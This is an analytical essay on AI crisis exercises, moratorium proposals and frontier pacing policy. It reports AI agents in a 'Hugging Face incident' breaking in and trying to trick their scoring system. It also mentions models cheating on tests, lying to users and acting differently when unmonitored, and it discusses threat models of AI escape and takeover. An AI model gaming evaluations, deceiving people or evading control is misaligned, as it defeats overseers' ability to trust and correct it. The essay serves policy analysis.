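Exercises are good at revealing which powers and information a government lacks. Players in every Robot Insurgency session wanted to shut down infected or vulnerable machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that built and ran them, some of which were foreign. Having nothing better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. This finding does not depend on how likely the scenario is. If experienced officials cannot say who could turn off a dangerous system, the government's plans have a gap, whether a rogue AI or an ordinary hacker is responsible.

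In the European exercises, a similar weakness appeared when ministers had to rely on a developer's own assessment of its model. Outsiders in the Hugging Face incident also depended on what OpenAI chose to show them. This independent evidence from a real event strengthens the case that the problem exists outside the exercises.

Players can also do things the organizers never considered. In April 2025, Georgia Tech tried out a half-day simulation in which faculty members played governments, international organizations and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the scenario, the World Health Organization issued a preliminary report that pathogens developed with AI were spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic instability worldwide. Other players took advantage of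 the disorder. The simulation's director, Parv Mahajan, said there was "no way I could have predicted that response."

The lockdown revealed a possibility that the organizers had missed, and other governments would be wise to think about it. Mahajan also thought that it revealed a lot about how unprepared countries might react, but that goes too far, because a Georgia Tech faculty member made the decision, not a Chinese official with access to Chinese intelligence and responsibility for the consequences. The simulation gives no reason to think that China is more likely than any other country to respond this way.

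The same problem affects exercises with more experienced players. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organizations. In one session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. The organizers wanted a wide range of views, which is sensible when nobody knows which issues will matter most, but it means the players were not a representative sample of the people who would make the decisions.

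Even a perfect sample would need many more sessions. If half of all such groups would make a particular choice, there is still a one in 16 chance that four groups in a row would make it, and an observer could easily conclude that nearly every group would. Intelligence Rising's 43 games provide stronger evidence. If one game in 15 tended to end with a team delaying deployment over safety, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no delays in 43 games, so players of that game almost certainly delay very rarely. More games could make this estimate more precise, but they could not show how often real executives would delay.

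Smith and colleagues do not claim to have measured such probabilities. They recommend games for problems where the important factors and their relationships are still unclear, and they say that judging which policies are best would require many more runs of a single scenario. They also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions to sharpen the discussion, which probably improved the conversations but makes the sessions harder to compare.

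Experimental wargames try to solve this by running the same scenario many times and changing one feature. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends them for studying how AI could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. To study a pause, researchers could randomly assign groups of officials to two versions of a crisis that differ only in whether the staff's list of options includes a halt to training. If many more groups chose to halt when it was on the list, that would be good evidence that the framing affected the decision. But it would be hard to find enough senior officials who can spare the time.

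Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but their games would be weaker evidence about people. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that governments should not use such games to inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. One reason is that the same model may both play a country and determine the results of its actions. If the model tends to write dramatic stories, it could produce a war that is mistaken for evidence about how governments behave. Matlin would use these games only to look for failures in AI agents that might influence real decisions. Human facilitators' storytelling habits can also shape a game's outcome, though to a lesser degree.

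People who run exercises reply that the purpose is to prepare, not to predict. Rich Girven of RAND describes preparedness as a discipline that people have to practice before they need it. On this view, a scenario can be useful even if it never happens, because officials learn whom they would need to call and what they do not know. Smith and colleagues add that governments will probably make much of their AI policy in response to crises rather than settle it in advance, so rehearsing a crisis is better than meeting one unprepared.

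This is a good defense of holding exercises, but a weaker one of citing them as evidence that leaders would race or cooperate. Practice can also teach bad habits if the scenarios are too similar. Officials who have rehearsed only Chinese attacks may suspect China first in the next attack, even though the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company's own tests. Varying the culprit, and sometimes leaving its identity unknown until the end, would reduce that risk with little extra effort.

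## The case for a moratorium

Few players in the crisis exercises could choose to halt AI development. Outside the exercises, researchers, campaigners and a US senator have repeatedly called for a halt since 2023. Their proposals range from a six-month break in training to a permanent ban, but most rest on the same argument.

### Why the burden of proof would fall on developers

The argument is mainly about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it out. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of such systems, and it starts with how developers make AI. Automated training sets a model's weights, as many as trillions of them, and nobody writes the model's behavior line by line. People cannot read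 the weights well enough to know why a model made a choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. They also cannot edit the weights to give the model a goal they choose.

Developers also still fail at problems much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can get around models' safeguards, and models sometimes cheat on tests or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were trying to trick the system that scored them. With most technologies, engineers can learn from such failures and repair the damage. But a system capable of permanently taking power from humanity might leave nobody able to correct the mistake, and the hardest problems of control may appear only once systems are that capable. Supporters of a moratorium conclude that developers should have to show that a superintelligence would stay under control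 before they build one.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but nuclear regulators and others already demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Even a 2 percent risk would be more than any regulator would allow at a power station.

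*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates the book's claims and finds that the book supports its account of the danger far more fully than two claims about the remedy: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must adopt one now. A halt reduces the danger only if people use the time to learn how to control more capable systems, or if it lasts until they do. People also disagree about the downsides of delay.

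Scher and colleagues give reasons to doubt that developers will succeed, but do not try to prove that they will fail. Those reasons are enough only if the burden of proof lies with the developer. People who think a new technology should be legal until someone shows that it is harmful will want more. Scher and colleagues agree that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because a mistake could be permanent.

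### What each proposal would stop

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organized an open letter in 2023 and a shorter public statement in 2025. PauseAI, a campaign group, and MIRI proposed international agreements. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, brought the idea to Congress in two bills.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the stop |
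|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time: at least six months |
| PauseAI, October 2024 version | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
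| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above a fixed amount of computation, and research that leads toward superintelligence | A way to develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades |
| Sanders's data center bill, March 2026 | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States | New laws on AI safety, workers and data centers, one of which expressly lifts the moratorium |
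| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, permanently; work on other advanced AI, temporarily | For the temporary pause, a fully staffed federal AI department with clear rules |

GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model when the 2023 letter appeared. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), other AI research could have continued, and companies could have kept selling their existing systems. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a pause. Companies, including xAI, which Musk now heads, have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4.

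PauseAI (2024) kept GPT-4 as the limit but replaced the six-month time limit with a condition. It urged the United States, or California alone, to start immediately. It also wanted a global pause, because it accepted that no country or company would give up its competitive advantage for long while others continued. PauseAI now asks for a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development" without mentioning GPT-4, and ultimately wants a binding treaty.

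The Statement on Superintelligence is a single sentence that people with very different worries could sign. More than 70,000 people have signed it, by the Future of Life Institute's count, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Prince Harry, whom the institute quotes in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The prohibition it calls for might stop less at first than a six-month pause would, because a company could keep training stronger models as long as none of them was superintelligent. Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, so two signatories could disagree about whether any company needs to stop today.

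The MIRI treaty is meant to remove that uncertainty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, a rough measure of how much computing power goes into a model. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. People could still use existing models.

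Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or an equivalent number of other chips, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, 16 would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a model large enough to require monitoring, but would struggle to reach the cap.

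The limits on research would be more intrusive. Because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computation, the coalition would ban some research and use interviews and whistleblowers to look for violations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They consider these drawbacks smaller than those of a race to superintelligence.

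Sanders's first bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would let companies keep training AI in the data centers they had, but they could not build or upgrade any until Congress had met a long list of conditions. The government would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centers could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

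A critical essay in the magazine Asterisk argued that blocking construction would barely slow AI. One reader replied in the comments that, with the export controls, the bill was the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering. That may have been true in March, but many of the bill's conditions have little to do with controlling AI. Even if researchers solved the control problem, the moratorium could still stay in place because of a dispute over union jobs.

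Sanders introduced the second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After the pause, companies would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

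Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump, who opposes such restrictions, could also veto it.

### What the public wants

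Nobody spoke for the general public in the crisis exercises, but pollsters have asked Americans about AI several times since. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

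Neither result shows support for a moratorium. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want stricter testing, a slower pace or a complete stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Yet a poll published the same month found that 68 percent of US voters supported Sanders and Casar's plan, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The two results are compatible, because someone who prefers a slowdown to a stop may still support a bill that pauses development until safety rules exist, especially if the only alternative is to oppose the bill. The plan also combines a temporary pause, a permanent ban and a new regulator, so the poll doesn't show which part people liked. In an October survey, just over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence, according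 to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

Setting conditions for lifting a moratorium probably raises support too. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the Future of Life Institute's own polling found 64 percent agreement with the position in its 2025 Statement and only 5 percent support for the status quo. The Statement would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public accept it, so even people who look forward to it can agree. Support would probably be lower if pollsters added that Chinese companies would carry on regardless, and higher if they first described the Hugging Face break-in.

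These surveys asked different people different questions, so the gaps between their results do not precisely measure the effect of wording. They are strong evidence that most Americans want more caution than they are getting, but much weaker evidence that most would accept a halt lasting decades. They also show that superintelligence does not currently have strong public buy-in, which is one of the Statement's two conditions.

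### Whether anyone can define what to stop

The Sanders–Casar bill shows how hard it is to define superintelligence. When the two lawmakers announced the bill on September 3, its definition included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The best current models arguably do that already. The version introduced three weeks later is narrower and, as Stan describes it, covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A court might still have to decide whether to compare the system with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

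The bill's other definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No one can safely test for that directly, so the bill also lists "precursor characteristics," such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters because models already sometimes deceive users, so a strict ban on deception could cover products now on sale.

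A limit on training computation is much clearer, but computation is only a rough guide to danger. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts at ten times the cap in MIRI's proposed treaty, so the bill would allow a model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, while the treaty would prohibit it. Any fixed limit also becomes less protective as algorithms improve, so regulators have to lower it or restrict research, as MIRI proposes.

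Supporters of a moratorium reply that a government can define one without knowing exactly when AI becomes dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* quotes a draft treaty article that would prohibit activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Laws often work this way. A speed limit does not mark the speed at which driving becomes dangerous, and it slows many drivers who would have arrived safely. So a government can define a moratorium if it is willing to forbid a lot of harmless work. Deciding how much to forbid is harder, and a low cap combined with restrictions on research would forbid a great deal.

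### When a temporary stop would end

Of these proposals, only the 2023 letter gives a length in months, and that length is a minimum. The other halts would last until certain conditions are met, which critics fear might never happen. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a broad consensus. A deeper problem is that if the only convincing way to show that people can control a superintelligence is to build one, no amount of research during the halt could justify ending it.

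Supporters can answer that if a developer cannot say in advance what evidence would establish safety, that is a reason to wait, because going ahead would ask everyone else to take part in an experiment. Researchers could also measure some progress without building anything more capable. They could test, for example, whether users can still get around a model's safeguards, or whether the model still cheats when it detects no monitoring. As long as developers fail such tests, there is a good case for extending the halt. Passing them would not prove that a much more capable system was safe, so the tests give stronger grounds for continuing a moratorium than for ending one.

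The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has a clearer end, but that end depends on how quickly the government hires staff and writes rules, not on researchers' progress in controlling AI. A president who wanted faster development could fill the department quickly and approve weak rules, while one who opposed AI could leave positions empty and prolong the pause indefinitely. The bill would be stronger if the pause also depended on specific safety results, even though experts would disagree about which ones.

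### What the failure of the 2023 letter shows

Critics can also point out that the most famous open letter calling for a pause changed no company's plans. This is good evidence that a public appeal alone cannot stop a race, but it does not show that a law or treaty would fail, because companies were free to ignore the letter. Casar argues that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

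Anthropic later promised to stop under certain conditions, in 2023, and OpenAI and Meta did the same in 2025. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office claimed on September 3 that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had just paused part of its training for two weeks. But Anthropic had dropped its pledge in February, which supports Casar's point that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient.

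Some AI company employees now want the decision made by law. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Their employers' leaders have not gone that far. The findings in the U.S. Senate data center bill quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. These offers commit the two companies to little while nobody else has agreed, so they are weak evidence that either would stop, but they give governments something specific to ask for.

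## The case for slowing down together

Supporters of pacing want developers to raise AI capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. They think developers can make more capable AI safe along the way, and they want benefits such as new medicines and better defenses against hackers to keep coming. Supporters of a moratorium, by contrast, want developers to stop until someone shows that more capable AI is safe.

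They also want the leading developers to slow down at the same time, because a company that slows alone mostly changes who is in front. A reader replying to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrated this with rough numbers. The most powerful AI might have an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the most careful company builds it in a hurry, but a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If the careful company stops alone, the chance falls to 60 percent. If every company slows down, the careful one can keep its place and use the time to raise the chance above 80 percent.

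These numbers are guesses, and each company can easily believe that it is the careful one. The argument also assumes that stopping has no effect on what rivals do, which Geoffrey Irving and others dispute. But the argument explains why the main proposals of 2026 are for joint action.

### From a warning to a plan

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark and published on June 4, described how much of its development work the company was handing to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

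The amount of code a team writes is a loose measure of its progress, since it can write eight times as much without learning eight times as much. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That speedup is large, though much smaller than the increase in code.

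Scientific American quotes a sentence from the June paper saying that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. That means preparing to slow down without yet doing so, which is more cautious than the industrywide pause Fortune described the paper as urging.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July took a similar position. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. People could sign it without believing that anyone should slow down yet, so the signatures are good evidence that many people who build these systems expect to need a way to slow development, but weaker evidence that they wanted a slowdown in July.

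The AI Futures Project had just published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which imagines an international agreement that comes before any serious national regulation. All AI research would become public, partly to make cheating easier to notice. A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* started from the opposite end, with rules that Washington could impose on American companies by itself. It sets out four options:

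| Option | What companies would have to do | A weakness the group sees |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | Use, for example, 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are weaker and the time is worth less |
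| Older models only | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level, such as 1 percent a month | Companies will press the assessors to find little risk |

The group considered the risk limit the best of the four options if a government could run it well, because it would reward a company for becoming safer and not merely for being slow. As an illustration, the group supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a risk limit could cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a cumulative 40 percent in about 17 months. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the one-in-a-billion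 chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that US regulators allow an aircraft. Anyone who thinks a 10 percent risk justifies a halt would reject it.

The group also disagreed about when to begin. All its members wanted aggressive pacing once AI could fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030. Some thought starting in July 2026 would be clearly good, while others expected little or no benefit that early. All of them, however, supported a moderate trial.

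### What rivals agreed to in September

In September the chief executive of a leading developer argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had seen little sense in one in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models can do both, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

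He gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that a similar group of agents with greater capabilities could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

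Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give embedded outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

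Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would admit them too, and welcomed federal safety standards. Amodei had warned that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. But Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption before working on safety. In an interview that month, he said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

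Elon Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down, but that view does not commit his company to any specific action. Before Amodei's essay appeared, Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, had conditionally offered to support a pause, so his offer does not show that he supported the three steps. Amodei also had not yet named a number of days or months, so even a rival who fully agreed with him was not committing to a particular pace.

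Altman's quick promise on evaluators supports Amodei's theory of a "race to the top," in which one company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers start to expect it elsewhere, and competitors copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. Amodei accepts that leading the field speeds it up, but he thinks a leader has more influence. Admitting evaluators is also a relatively easy practice to copy, because a company can do it without delaying the training of its next model.

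### Five principles for a law

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the September plan into an outline for US legislation with five principles. The first, risk assessment, would require a company to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly.

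The second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organizations they license. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, its training, or its use inside the company. The power over internal use matters because a model can speed up research, or escape, before it is released. Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined procedure to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

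The third would require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who could judge whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described. Anthropic had agreed in October to let METR do this.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

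The fifth principle, pacing the frontier itself, is the broadest. Amodei favors blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security improve to match. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports the first three principles and likes the idea of a wait, but prefers to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Lifland expects constant disputes over which models are too risky, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. An auditor can measure computing power more easily than risk, though a cap on it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

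Amodei also argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Under his proposal, a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of the essay, strongly agrees with both points.

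### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

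*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, over several months, dozens of the company's technical employees had also switched from core capabilities work to teams responsible for security, safeguards and alignment. More than 100 others were now following, including several of the most senior people in capabilities work. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, but the transfers are a real sacrifice, because those people would otherwise have been making models more capable.

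Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until the company has improved its classifiers, the automated filters that detect misuse. It protects the public from misuse but does not by itself slow research, since a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one.

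When Anthropic finishes training a model more capable than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using that model to help improve its successors. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. The wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one he wants the law to require. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time less than two weeks earlier.

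### How a waiting period slows the cycle

Amodei needs a way to separate dangerous self-improvement from ordinary use of AI. Developers have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor with nobody involved or even able to follow the work. A waiting period avoids having to decide which tasks in between are too dangerous, because it depends on a model's age. During the wait, the company can still use an older model for research and test the new one.

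Suppose, for example, that each new model takes as much research as a company can do in 120 days with its current model, and that each new model doubles the speed of research. During a wait, the company keeps working with the newest model it is allowed to use. The table gives the days between one model and the next. The last column uses nine months, the age limit in the AI Futures Project's third option.

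| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 270-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 60 | 67 | 90 | 120 |
| Third | 30 | 37 | 60 | 120 |
| Fourth | 15 | 22 | 30 | 75 |
| Fifth | 7.5 | 14.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 232.5 | 260.5 | 330 | 495 |

Without a wait, each model takes half as long as the last, so any number of further models would arrive before day 240. People would have about a week to study the fourth model before the fifth replaced it, and then less and less time. A wait of any fixed length prevents this, because no model can help with research until its wait is over. Amodei says the 14-day wait is enough to prevent "the tightest version" of the loop. In reality, waiting for chips and long experiments would also slow research, so progress would not accelerate so regularly.

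The example also shows why a wait delays research by less than its full length. In the 14-day column, each gap after the first is seven days longer than it would be with no wait, because during the wait the company keeps working with the previous model, at half the speed the new one would allow. In general, if a new model multiplies the speed of research by *r*, a wait of *w* days adds *w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days per model, as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. If the new model speeds up research by only 20 percent, a 60-day wait adds 10 days.

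A waiting period therefore has the greatest effect when self-improvement is fastest. People who doubt that AI will soon transform research have little reason to oppose a waiting period, because if they are right, it will barely slow anyone down. This is an advantage over a fixed cap on computing power, which would slow companies even if the danger never appeared.

More detailed forecasts give broadly similar delays. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and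 a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large.

Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement. A developer could weaken the rule by making many minor upgrades and arguing that none was significant enough to count. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published before Amodei's second essay, proposes closing this loophole by applying the rule to a whole family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

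The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific incident, such as an attack by another AI. This exception would be valuable in a crisis, but a company in a race would have an obvious motive to claim an emergency so that it could use its model sooner.

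### What other developers have done since September

OpenAI has matched some of Anthropic's steps and proposed a different kind of limit. In September it said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Altman has since briefed employees on three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases" and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.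 Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up.

As Reece (2026) notes in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how far ahead of people it gets. A waiting period could work together with a limit on superintelligence, since AI would keep advancing after the wait and companies could still reach the limit at full speed without one. But OpenAI's limit would restrict the company less today because it would apply mainly to systems that do not yet exist. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

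According to Reece, they would also like developers to share each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. This could help outsiders see how big an advance each new model is, although perplexity is a poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous.

Google DeepMind appears to be going faster. Its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains and quicker releases, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Financial Times. His remark appeared on November 29, a day before Anthropic announced its delay. If Google keeps using each new model immediately to develop its successor while Anthropic waits, the wait will put Anthropic at a disadvantage and barely slow the frontier, which is the outcome supporters of joint pacing fear.

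### Whether the steps are large enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the steps are far too small. If six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait after each would delay that system by 84 days. Häggström likens this to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

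Even 84 days may be too high an estimate, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the wait. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay less than half as long. Lifland calculates that the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by even less, only two or three days, while acknowledging that this is probably a slight underestimate because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial," which is reasonable in a commercial race where American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart. But a delay that matters commercially to one company can make almost no difference to when the world faces a dangerous system.

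Some readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it. Embedded evaluators could also check it. But even a real delay could set Anthropic's progress back by less than six weeks.

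The value of a short wait depends partly on how much time is left. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. That is earlier than many other forecasts. If it is right, four more months would extend the remaining time by more than a quarter, and the 14-day wait by less than a tenth.

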